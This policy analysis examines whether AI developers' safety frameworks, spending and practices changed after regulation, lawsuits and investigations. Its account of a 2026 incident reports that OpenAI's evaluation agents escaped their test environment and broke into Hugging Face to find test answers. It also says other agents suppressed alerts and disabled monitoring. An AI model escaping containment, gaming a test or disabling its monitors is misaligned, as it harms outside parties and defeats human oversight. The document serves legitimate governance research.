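A company can easily keep promises that require little. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compared the twelve published frameworks with risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It scored each framework from 0 to 100% on 65 weighted criteria, giving less credit for "we may consider" than for "we will". Anthropic scored 34%, OpenAI 33% and Cohere, the lowest, 8%. The median was 18%. A company that copied its rivals' best practice on every criterion would score 54%, compared with 51% in the version of the paper mentioned earlier.

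The biggest gap between common and best practice is in governance, meaning who makes decisions about risk and who checks them. The median framework scored zero on having a senior executive responsible for risk, and seven of the twelve frameworks scored zero on internal audit. Other industries have long known how to do both, so inexperience with AI is a poor excuse for leaving them out. The reasons may include the cost of the permanent staff that both measures require and reluctance to give anyone inside the company the power to stop a release.

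Stelling and colleagues scored the companies' documents, not their conduct. They give the example of xAI, which released its Grok 4 model in July 2025 without a model card, the report that normally accompanies a new model. The company's framework committed it to sharing the results of its safety tests. Grok 4's cyber abilities also exceeded the danger thresholds in xAI's draft framework, and the company published its full framework the next month without those thresholds. One reason for caution about the rankings is that SaferAI, where the researchers worked, had helped G42 write the framework that came third.

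### How the promises changed

Seven of the twelve developers have rewritten their frameworks at least once. Zhu compared the old and new texts of twelve revisions, sentence by sentence. A commitment is any statement that binds the company to a practice, at any strength from "must" to "may". A change is material if it alters what the commitment covers, what triggers it, who has to act, how firmly it binds the company, what the company discloses, or what happens as a result. The comparison covers 710 commitments, about 540 from the older versions and 173 that appear only in the newer ones, though the published counts have a small discrepancy.

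Zhu found that 230 of the 306 commitments in the older versions that changed materially, or 75%, became weaker, disappeared, or moved to another document or a list of recommendations. The share falls to 70% without commitments that became stronger in one respect and weaker in another, which Zhu counted as weakened.

The 75% is a share of only the promises that changed. The 230 losses are about 43% of all promises in the older versions. Companies also added 173 commitments, so a count of every material change gives slightly more additions and improvements than losses. These counts show that companies were much more likely to loosen an existing promise than to tighten it. They can't show whether the frameworks became weaker overall, because one promise to stop training a dangerous model may matter more than ten promises to hold meetings.

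Companies often didn't say exactly what they had changed. For eight of the revisions, the company published an account, such as a list of changes or a blog post. Zhu found that 64% of the material changes in these revisions could not be identified from the account. For about half of those, the company named the general subject but not the particular promise or the direction of the change. If these count as announced, the unannounced share falls to 30%. xAI made the other four revisions and published no account of any of them.

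Companies left 70% of weakened promises unannounced, compared with 52% of strengthened ones. Under a looser definition of an announcement, the figures are 33% and 30%, so companies seem to have been vaguer about weakened promises but not much more likely to leave them out entirely.

Some individual changes are easier to interpret than the totals. Google DeepMind had defined one danger level as AI substantially speeding up AI progress, "e.g. 2x", compared with 2020 to 2024. It removed the number and the dates, and described its definitions as "sharpened". Meta changed its response to a high-risk model from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations", and disclosed this in its list of changes.

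Microsoft's revision of February 2026 is small, but it is the most relevant to the effect of laws because few cases connect a voluntary promise to a mandate so directly. The company had promised to discuss improvements to its framework every six months. It changed this to at least every twelve months "to align with regulatory obligations". The EU's Code calls for companies to review their frameworks at least every twelve months. Microsoft had been doing more than this before the rule, then cut back to the legal minimum, as a company might do after a safe-harbour law specifies how much security is enough.

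The study's main weakness is that AI models did most of the coding. Anthropic's Claude models classified the changes under Zhu's direction, and Zhu settled disputed cases. No other person coded the documents independently, and Anthropic wrote two of the twelve revisions. When two different Claude models recoded a sample of 50 commitments, they put the weakening share at 77% to 78%, compared with 85% under Zhu's final codes for the same sample. The recoding still found mostly weakening, but the exact percentages are less reliable than their margins of error suggest.

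#### Before and after California's law

SB 53 requires companies to justify material changes, so after it took effect on 1 January 2026 they might have weakened fewer promises or explained more of the changes. Zhu compared revisions published before and after that date. The single-company rows in this table come from Zhu's counts for each revision.

| | Before 1 January 2026 | After |
|---|---|---|
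| **Changes that weakened or removed a promise** | 78% (113 of 144) | 72% (117 of 162) |
| Anthropic | 82% | 93% |
| Google DeepMind | 74% | 38% |
| xAI | 59% | 71% |
| **Changes the company's account did not identify** | 60% (92 of 153) | 67% (160 of 239) |
| Anthropic | 56% | 67% |
| Google DeepMind | 75% | 48% |

The share of weakening revisions fell slightly and the share of unannounced revisions rose slightly, but there are too few revisions for either change to be good evidence about the law. The weakening figures cover six revisions before and six after, while the unannounced figures leave out xAI and cover only three before and five after. Of the 56 ways to divide those eight revisions into groups of three and five, 11 would make the group of three look better by at least as much as it does here, so a gap of this size could easily arise by chance.

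There are many more changes than revisions, but counting changes doesn't solve the problem of a small sample. One team usually writes a whole revision at one time and for one set of reasons, so the 86 changes in Anthropic's largest revision are closer to one observation than to 86.

The two periods also include different companies. Only Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI revised their frameworks in both, and they moved in different directions. OpenAI revised its framework before the law, and Meta, Microsoft and Naver revised theirs after it. Meta was one of the few companies that strengthened more promises than it weakened. Without Meta, the later weakening share would be 77%, almost the same as the earlier one.

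The dividing date is doubtful too. xAI's framework of 30 December 2025 counts as a revision made before the law, though the company may well have written it to comply. Any company that prepared early would have changed its framework in the "before" period, a problem that also affected the studies of breach notification. There is also no good comparison group, since nearly all the companies that revised their frameworks were subject to one of these laws or could expect to be.

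One reason SB 53 might not have reduced the share of unannounced changes is that it requires a company to justify changes to its framework, but not to list each promise that changed. A company can comply with a general explanation, and such explanations left many changes unidentified before the law. Zhu proposes that laws should require a list of each changed promise.

### Anthropic's commitment to pause

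Anthropic made the best-known change. GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance, reports in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic originally committed to pause developing and deploying its models if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before the models reached the next level of danger.

Anthropic weakened this commitment in two steps. In October 2024, it replaced a promise to pause scaling or delay new models with a promise to "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels". Zhu found no mention of this change in the company's account of the revision. The new policy still included a promise to pause training if a model in development became capable enough to need stronger security than Anthropic had. In February 2026, Anthropic removed that promise too in the third version of the policy, and this time it announced the change.

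Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) commits the company to delay only if it has, or will soon have, a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon develop one like it. It will then delay as needed to keep catastrophic risk contained, but only for as long as it believes it has a significant lead. The policy begins with recommendations for the whole industry and puts commitments that depend on competitors in a separate appendix. It also provides for regular risk reports and a procedure for outside experts to review them. By Zhu's count, the revision weakened or removed 56 commitments, strengthened 4 and added 26.

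#### The company's reasons

Anthropic attributed the revision to what it had learned in more than two years about the policy's benefits and shortcomings. It described the new commitments as more realistic and achievable alone, and said that the industry would have to deal with some risks together. An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. A board member wrote that the new system was more flexible than "tying [ourselves] to the mast".

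Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* reports that Anthropic, in a statement to Business Insider, blamed the change on "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. SB 53 had been in force for eight weeks, but it doesn't require anyone to pause, so a company that paused alone would still have lost customers to rivals that carried on.

This argument is serious. If a rival releases an equally dangerous model a month later, the public gains at most a month of safety, and the more careful company loses some of its influence over what happens next. It is the same free-rider problem that stops polluting firms from keeping up voluntary cuts, and a law that bound every developer would solve it.

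#### The critics' case

Critics reply that competition was foreseeable because Anthropic already had rivals in 2023. They argue that a promise to pause matters most when others won't, and that one that applies only when a company is comfortably ahead does nothing in a close race, when companies are most tempted to take risks. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely believe it broke its commitments, and that some now consider AI companies' safety promises worthless. He asks why any other company should make the commitment if Anthropic can't.

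The timing supports part of the criticism. Anthropic said it wanted to restructure the policy before its models reached the higher danger levels, so it made the promise when a pause was a distant possibility and withdrew it when one was becoming more likely. We would expect a firm to treat a measure this way if it could cancel it without penalty. The company may still have meant the promise in 2023 and underestimated how hard it would be to keep.

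The dates are less helpful in deciding whether the threat of law had kept the promise in place. Anthropic first weakened the promise 16 days after Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047. The timing is consistent with the company relaxing once the bill had failed, but it had probably written most of the revision before the veto. Anthropic weakened the promise again after California had passed a law, so it wasn't responding to the end of a legal threat.

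#### Changed text and changed practice

A company can weaken its safety policy without reducing its safety work. Anthropic's promise to pause would have cost it revenue only if a model had needed protections that weren't ready. If this never happened while the promise was in force, neither making nor dropping the promise changed the company's revenue. But the promise did give Anthropic a reason to pay for protections in advance, since it would have had to stop work if they were late. Without the promise, it can continue even if they are late. It might still devote the same staff and computing power to safety out of concern for its reputation, for customers or for safety itself.

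Anthropic did restrict a model in the first half of 2026. According to the Future of Life Institute, the company's Mythos system found thousands of previously unknown software flaws and wrote programs to exploit them without human help, and Anthropic released a safeguarded successor, Fable 5, to the public in June. Delaying a release in this way is a safety investment, and Anthropic did it in the same half-year as the weaker policy. The company may have had other reasons to be cautious, such as the damage and lawsuits that would have followed if criminals had used an unprotected version.

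A company's practice can also get worse while its written commitments stay the same, as happened when xAI released Grok 4 without the promised report. Zhu's figures measure only the written commitments, so finding out what companies did requires examining their practice directly.

### The AI Safety Index

With its index, the Future of Life Institute tries to judge whether AI companies kept and funded their commitments. For the July 2026 edition, seven experts graded nine companies from A to F, using 37 indicators in six areas and evidence gathered up to 3 June. The institute combined public documents with a survey, which five of the companies returned.

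| Company | Overall, December 2025 | Overall, July 2026 | Safety frameworks, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B− |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | C |
| Meta | D | D+ | C− |
| Z.ai | D | D− | D− |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | D− | D− |
| xAI | D | F | D |
| DeepSeek | D | F | F |
| Mistral | Not graded | F | F |

Of the eight companies graded in both editions, four did worse in July, one did better and three stayed the same. SB 53 took effect between the two editions, but the grades, like Zhu's revisions, are a poor test of the law's effect. The institute added two indicators, on major safety incidents and on military use, which could have lowered a company's grade without any change in its behaviour. The experts also choose their own weights for the indicators, so a half-grade change may reflect their judgement as much as the companies' conduct.

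The institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, like Anthropic, had weakened or cancelled promises to pause, in some cases by making them depend on what competitors do. At least one reviewer called this a "moving goalpost", and the institute recommended that Anthropic reverse its February change. Because four competitors retreated, competitive pressure explains the retreats better than anything particular to Anthropic. A company may also find it easier to drop a promise once another has done so.

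Anthropic and OpenAI have since said that they support the option of slowing or pausing development, and the head of Google DeepMind has said he would support a pause too. All three set the condition that companies in several countries stop at the same time under terms that everyone can verify. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's October prospectus as saying that the company would let evaluators work inside it but won't slow down unless the rest of the industry does.

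Mistral, which is based in the EU, the region with the strictest AI law, had the lowest grade. This is weak evidence about the effect of the EU's rules, because they apply to any company that sells its models in Europe, wherever it is based, and the Commission could not enforce them until two months after the institute stopped collecting evidence.

The companies also reported in the survey how much of their own frameworks they had implemented. Google DeepMind said all of it, Anthropic and Meta said most, and OpenAI said implementation was still in progress. Companies that had implemented most of their framework were asked to name what was missing, but the published answers from Anthropic and Meta don't include this. Because the companies rated themselves, a candid company could easily look worse than an optimistic one.

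### Staff, computing power and time

The scores and grades reviewed so far are weak evidence of what companies spent. The survey included a question about how many full-time technical staff worked on each company's safety research teams. Only Z.ai gave a number, "10+", and it described a team that works mainly on the immediate safety of its products. OpenAI listed eight teams and projects, and Anthropic and Meta also named teams, but none of the three said how many people worked on them. The reviewers found no evidence that xAI had a meaningful safety team.

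Even headcounts could mislead. If ten engineers who filter harmful requests moved from a company's product group to its safety group, its safety staff would appear to grow without any new hires.

#### OpenAI's 20 percent

OpenAI made the most specific promise of resources, on 5 July 2023, about two weeks before the White House commitments. It said that over the next four years it would devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by that date to working out how to control AI systems much more intelligent than people. A new team led by Ilya Sutskever, one of its founders, and Jan Leike would do the work.

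Both men left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote publicly that the team had struggled to get computing power. Fortune reported that month, citing people familiar with the team, that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests and had never come close to supplying the promised share. These accounts come from people who had left or who spoke anonymously, and OpenAI has not published figures that would confirm or refute them. OpenAI continued safety work in other teams, so the end of this one doesn't show whether total safety spending fell.

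No law required OpenAI to make the promise, and the company faced no penalty for failing to keep it. The promise covered 20% of the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If its capacity had then grown tenfold, that amount would have been 2% of the new total, and OpenAI could have kept the promise while safety research became a much smaller part of its work.

#### Anthropic's 6 percent

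More recently, Anthropic estimated that safety work used about 6% of its computing power for AI research and development between 13 and 20 July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). It estimated that AI-driven research and development used about 12%. These figures are more useful than any framework because they measure resources actually used, but they cover one week at one company and rely on its own definition of safety work.

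This 6% and OpenAI's 20% measure different things, so comparing them does not show that Anthropic spends less. OpenAI promised a share of all the computing power it had secured by a certain date, probably including some that would otherwise have served customers. Anthropic's figure is an estimate of how it divided its research computing in one week.

A company can also give safety more computing while safety's share falls. Suppose a company has 100 units of research computing and gives 10 to safety. Two years later, it has 300 units and gives safety 18. The share has dropped from 10% to 6%, while the amount has risen by 80%. The amount shows how many experiments the safety researchers can run, and the share shows whether their work is keeping up with the growth of the models they study.

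#### The prospectus

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October, was the public's first detailed look at the finances of a company that builds frontier models and little else. Its figures on computing power have drawn the most attention. Forlini (2026) reports that the company plans to spend up to $567 billion on computing. Hoffman, Gold and Goswami (2026) report $417 billion in future leases for computing and infrastructure, and Mowshowitz puts all the commitments at roughly $800 billion.

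These sums include the computing power that Anthropic will need to serve its customers, while the 6% covers only research, so neither the sums nor 6% of them is a figure for safety. Even with the lowest sum, an error of one percentage point would change the result by more than $4 billion.

The filing helps show who could protect a safety budget after the share sale. The company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, can generally elect and remove a majority of the board. The founders will hold 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. Mowshowitz points out that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust, and he doubts that the Trust will act specifically for AI safety. Ordinary shareholders could therefore do little to force or prevent a cut in safety spending.

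#### Testing time and money for others

The Future of Life Institute asked AI companies for the longest period an outside tester had continuous access to a model before their latest release. Both answers it published were "more than two weeks", and the longest option was more than five weeks. OpenAI added that outsiders finished their tests only after the model was in wide use inside the company.

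This evidence covers only one release per company, so it can't show a trend. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had given some staff and outside groups only days to test its newest models, compared with several months for earlier ones. A company can shorten testing without spending less on it, by adding testers or automating part of the work. But testers find some dangerous abilities only after weeks of trying, and more computing power can't always replace that time.

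OpenAI's non-profit, the OpenAI Foundation, has also committed an initial $25 billion to health and what it calls AI resilience, which includes independent testing, industry standards and basic safety research. In March 2026, it promised to invest at least $1 billion within a year. It hasn't said how much of this will go to AI resilience, and most of the money is still only promised. Funding outside researchers may do a great deal of good, but it doesn't show how carefully OpenAI tests its own models.

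#### What the missing figures prevent

No AI company appears to publish regular figures on its safety spending, staff or computing power, and nobody has assembled a series that allows companies to be compared. The available evidence is one company's estimate for one week, a 2023 promise that was broken or at least not verifiably kept, and a few survey answers. Even a prospectus that listed safety spending in full would cover only a few years at one company.

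Without such a series, nobody can tell which of the four versions of Tarn an AI company resembles. Suppose a company uses 6% of its research computing for safety in July 2026. It might have used 6% every year since 2021, regardless of legislation. It might have raised the share from 2% after California enacted SB 53, or cut it from 12% after Newsom vetoed SB 1047. The published figure would be the same in all three cases, so it cannot show whether or how the company responded to legislation.

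Researchers also cannot use difference-in-differences, as the better studies of data security did. Even good records of spending might not give a clear answer, because so few companies build frontier models. But they could at least show whether spending rose before a law, after it or not at all, and researchers could compare the dates of any increases with the dates in the public record.

The reports on testers' resources that companies must give the AI Office under the EU's Code may eventually supply some of the missing data, if the Office asks for them in a consistent form. But the data would begin only after the EU's duties took effect in August 2025, so they would not cover the years when companies could have acted before the law required it.

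## What AI companies changed after lawsuits and investigations

Lawsuits, investigations and most of the product changes that follow them can be dated, so their timing can be compared. Three things matter in each case: what the company did before the harm became public, what it did in the weeks after a suit or inquiry began, and whether it had already planned the change. If the change was already planned, the suit or inquiry may only have led the company to announce it sooner.

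### Chatbots and young users

Character.AI lets people chat with invented characters, many made by other users. In October 2024 a Florida mother sued the company over the death of her 14-year-old son, and other families sued over the following year. In December, less than two months after the Florida suit, the company introduced a separate version for teenagers.

The company went much further on 29 October 2025, when it announced that it would stop users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with the characters by 25 November. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI to Ban Children From Talking to Its Chatbots* (2025) describes the lawsuits and growing pressure from lawmakers. Until the ban took effect, teenagers could chat for two hours a day. The company also introduced a model that estimates a user's age from their conversations and other data, according to Financial Radars' *Chatbot's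 'Very, Very Bold' Move* (2025). The ban took effect on schedule, according to Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner.

Character.AI took a mild step within weeks of the first suit but imposed the ban only after a year of suits. The ban is stronger evidence of restraint because the company gave up part of its audience. But legislators were also pressing the company by then, so the suits don't fully explain the ban. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025) reported that the announcement also raised doubts about whether the age checks would work.

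OpenAI moved faster. In August 2025 the parents of a teenager sued it, alleging that ChatGPT had guided him to suicide, and about five weeks later, at the end of September, the company launched parental controls. On 23 September California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said that he was "encouraged" by OpenAI's response and thought it was working urgently to change ChatGPT, according to Insurance Journal's *California AG Encouraged by OpenAI’s Stance on Chatbot Harms* (2025). Bonta's office was also reviewing OpenAI's restructuring plan, so the company had a second reason to satisfy him. OpenAI may have begun work on the parental controls before the suit, since five weeks is a short time to design and release them. It had introduced reminders to take a break during long chats a few weeks before the parents sued.

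Florida became the first American state to sue OpenAI on 1 June 2026. It named the chief executive, Sam Altman, as a defendant and asked for up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). The state alleges that the company concealed serious risks and suppressed internal safety warnings (Florida Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*). In August, OpenAI introduced ChatGPT for Teens, a set of features with stricter protections and parental controls.

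On 14 October the attorneys general of Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own state's courts. Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) adds that the company already faced dozens of private suits. ChatGPT for Teens came out two months before the eight states sued, so their suits can't have prompted it, though Florida or the private suits might have.

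Eight U.S. states allege that OpenAI made ChatGPT too agreeable to win users' trust, and that the chatbot reinforces delusions and sometimes encourages people to harm themselves or others. They want courts to make the company change how ChatGPT works. Some also want to restrict the development of self-improving models unless OpenAI can show that the models are aligned with human values, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026).

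When eight states sued OpenAI over harm to children, the company replied that no system can be perfect and that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections". It listed parental controls, break reminders and age-appropriate models, all of which already existed, and promised more without naming any. OpenAI had reason to take the suits seriously, since Meta had recently agreed to pay $18 billion to settle claims over children's safety (Levy (2026), in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). But a company that has already changed its product after earlier suits may have less to announce when new ones arrive.

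### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with little human direction) escaped from the test environment. They broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, to look for answers to the test. California says there were about 700 agents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

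Most of the OpenAI dates in this table come from the company's own accounts, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) and *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The source for the 27 June alert is Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | OpenAI and Hugging Face | Governments |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using an unauthorised message board and reaching the internet | |
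| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, and staff let the evaluation continue | |
| 5 July | OpenAI opens a security incident, makes repairs and resumes testing | |
| 11 July | Agents run their own code on Hugging Face's servers | |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the break-in | |
| 21 July | OpenAI says its models were responsible | |
| 2 August | | The European Commission gains its enforcement powers |
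| 18 August | OpenAI reports a two-week training pause and new safeguards | |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its technical report | |
| September | | California announces an investigation, then sends a subpoena on the 30th |
| 14 October | | The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sends demands to OpenAI and Anthropic. Euronews reports EU requests for information to both |
| 16 November | | California sues OpenAI |
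| 4 December | | Bloomberg reports that the EU is preparing formal investigations of both companies |

#### What OpenAI had in place

Before the break-in, OpenAI was using monitors to read its models' reasoning in many of its main training runs and in most of its staff's use of coding agents, but not in these evaluations. It had also switched off the protections in customers' versions to measure the models' full hacking ability. In a later test, models were over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure with ChatGPT's usual set-up.

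OpenAI calculates that its current monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. The company improved its monitors using what it learned from the incident, so this estimate may overstate how well a system available in July would have worked. Even so, OpenAI had much of the technology and had not paid to use it everywhere. No customer would have noticed the gap, and a company that considers only its own losses tends to neglect this kind of risk.

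#### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI acted within days of learning that its models were responsible. OpenAI (2026) announced on 21 July that it was imposing strict controls on its infrastructure "at the cost of research velocity". It stopped running its most advanced models in research clusters where they could execute code or use tools with internet access, then let each project resume once it was safe. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks, on the latest models it planned to release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold in late August.

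The company then required monitoring for all such training and testing that involves tools and its more capable models. If a highest-priority alert comes in, staff must pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

These measures are safety investments, and unusually, some figures are available. OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors. This is unrelated to the 20% that OpenAI promised its safety team in 2023. Experts estimate that the computing for the investigation cost $4 million to $15 million, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Holding back the largest training run probably cost far more.

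OpenAI also says it moved staff to security, safety and alignment. Over roughly the same period, it lost several senior people in that field, including its heads of safety systems and ethics, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). It isn't clear whether the company had more or fewer people working on safety by the end of the summer.

#### Why OpenAI changed it

OpenAI gave two reasons for slowing down. One was the break-in, and the other was preliminary evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level for hacking ability in the company's own safety framework. Astra had no part in the break-in. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported on 7 August that the company was delaying the model for the second reason. OpenAI would therefore probably have adopted some of the new controls that summer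 even without the break-in. The wider monitoring also extended a system the company already ran. The halt to research in late July is the clearest response to the break-in, because OpenAI imposed it before deciding that Astra might be critical.

OpenAI made these changes three months before California sued, so they can't be a response to the suit. But the company had good reason to expect legal trouble. Bonta said his office had been "engaged with this incident since the start", and he had signed a binding agreement with OpenAI in 2025 that included security commitments, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026). The FTC began its own probe during the summer (CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). OpenAI may therefore have made the changes partly because it expected a lawsuit.

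### What the investigations added

California says OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it had lost control of agents during testing, after publicly disclosing only 27. OpenAI had asked two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to independently analyze only the events between 7 and 13 July (Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026)). That period excludes the warnings in May and June, although OpenAI described some of them in its own report.

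The EU's AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information after judging that the documents the companies had disclosed voluntarily were insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises Euronews. The request to Anthropic concerns a model that reached the internet during testing and gained access to three outside organisations.

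California's suit accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about its safety practices and of creating a public nuisance by endangering people. The state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", as Huo (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*. It wants a court to order changes to OpenAI's practices and to take any profits from the alleged violations. It also seeks penalties of $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and the company it controls.

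The size of those penalties depends on what the court counts as a violation. Counting each of the roughly 53 incidents that OpenAI kept private would give about 53 × $2,500 × 2 = $265,000, which is trivial for OpenAI, while counting a million misled Californians would give $5 billion. Until a court decides, other companies can't easily tell how much the suit raises their own liability risk.

OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that California seemed to be singling out the company over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He pointed to its published reports, stronger safeguards and new framework for recognising when agents depart from their instructions (Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Bonta answers part of this in his complaint, noting that OpenAI reported in October that agents it was using internally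 had suppressed alerts and disabled monitoring. The suit is less than three weeks old, so it is too early to look for changes it caused.

The FTC's demands to OpenAI and Anthropic run to more than 50 pages each. They cover safety incidents, safeguards, privacy policies and marketing, and the agency plans to make executives testify, according to Curi (2026), in *Scoop*. Anthropic has since said that the probe could bring significant costs and change how it designs its models, according to Axios's *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026). The warning shows that Anthropic takes the risk seriously, but a company preparing to sell shares has a legal reason to warn investors of such risks whether or not it plans to change anything.

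Formal EU investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic could begin in December or January and lead to fines of up to 3% of a company's yearly sales. The Commission says only that it is assessing the companies' replies (Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The AI Act exempts research, and lawyers disagree about whether the exemption covers models that break out during internal tests. If it does, the law is weakest in internal testing, where OpenAI's own safeguards were also weakest, and companies will need another reason to pay for safety there.

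### What these cases can't show

Nobody knows what OpenAI would have done in September 2025 if the teenager's parents had not sued. Other chatbot companies faced some of the same pressure from parents and legislators, and some may have added protections for teenagers without being sued. A researcher could compare when each company with a popular chatbot first introduced parental controls and age checks, to see whether those that had been sued acted sooner than the rest.

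That comparison would still be flawed because lawyers choose whom to sue. They are likely to pick companies with many young users and weak protections, and those companies also have the most room to improve. The Future of Life Institute's grades could help, but the evidence for its July edition stops two days after Florida sued. The next edition could show whether OpenAI's grade changed more than those of companies that no state has sued.

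Public anger and legal risk also tend to occur together. After the break-in, OpenAI faced bad publicity, worried customers and a coalition of attorneys general demanding more transparency (Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*). The order of events helps somewhat to separate their effects. OpenAI made its largest changes before any government had publicly opened an investigation, and announced no specific new measure in its reply to the eight states. This suggests that an embarrassing incident prompts a company to act faster than a new lawsuit over harms that are already well known. But two cases at one company are weak evidence for this, and the states' suits may still lead to court orders.

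Lawsuits after which a company changed nothing are hard to find. If families sued 20 chatbot companies and five added protections within a month, those five would announce the changes and reporters would cover them. Someone who started with the announcements and looked back for a lawsuit would find one every time, even though only a quarter of the companies had responded. The Character.AI and OpenAI cases are well known partly because the companies responded, so they probably overstate what a typical lawsuit achieves.

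### Whether other companies changed too

A lawsuit against one company could influence others that expect to be sued next. The chatbot cases show little sign of this. OpenAI launched its parental controls 11 months after the Florida mother sued Character.AI, but only five weeks after a family sued OpenAI itself. The first suit had already shown that a company might have to answer for a chatbot's conversations with a child, but OpenAI may have thought that a general assistant was less likely to face such claims than a site built around invented characters.

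Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, called the company's August 2026 pause a positive sign and a possible guide for others. She argued that companies should give themselves enough time to meet reasonable safety standards, whether by choice or because they have to. Axios saw no assurance that OpenAI or Anthropic would do so. A rival that kept training during OpenAI's pause would have gained two weeks on it. Anthropic cited the same kind of free-rider problem as a reason for dropping its own promise to pause.

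Officials, more than companies copying each other, have spread the consequences across the industry. The FTC sent demands to OpenAI and Anthropic on the same day and plans to send more to other AI organisations. Bonta says he is watching whether the wider industry complies with state law. In October, a federal task force that the FTC's chairman co-chairs responded to Anthropic's misuse of government systems by ordering the whole industry to report and fix incidents immediately. Curi calls this a mandate, though its legal basis is unclear. If the order is binding, even companies that have never had an incident must now prepare to report one.
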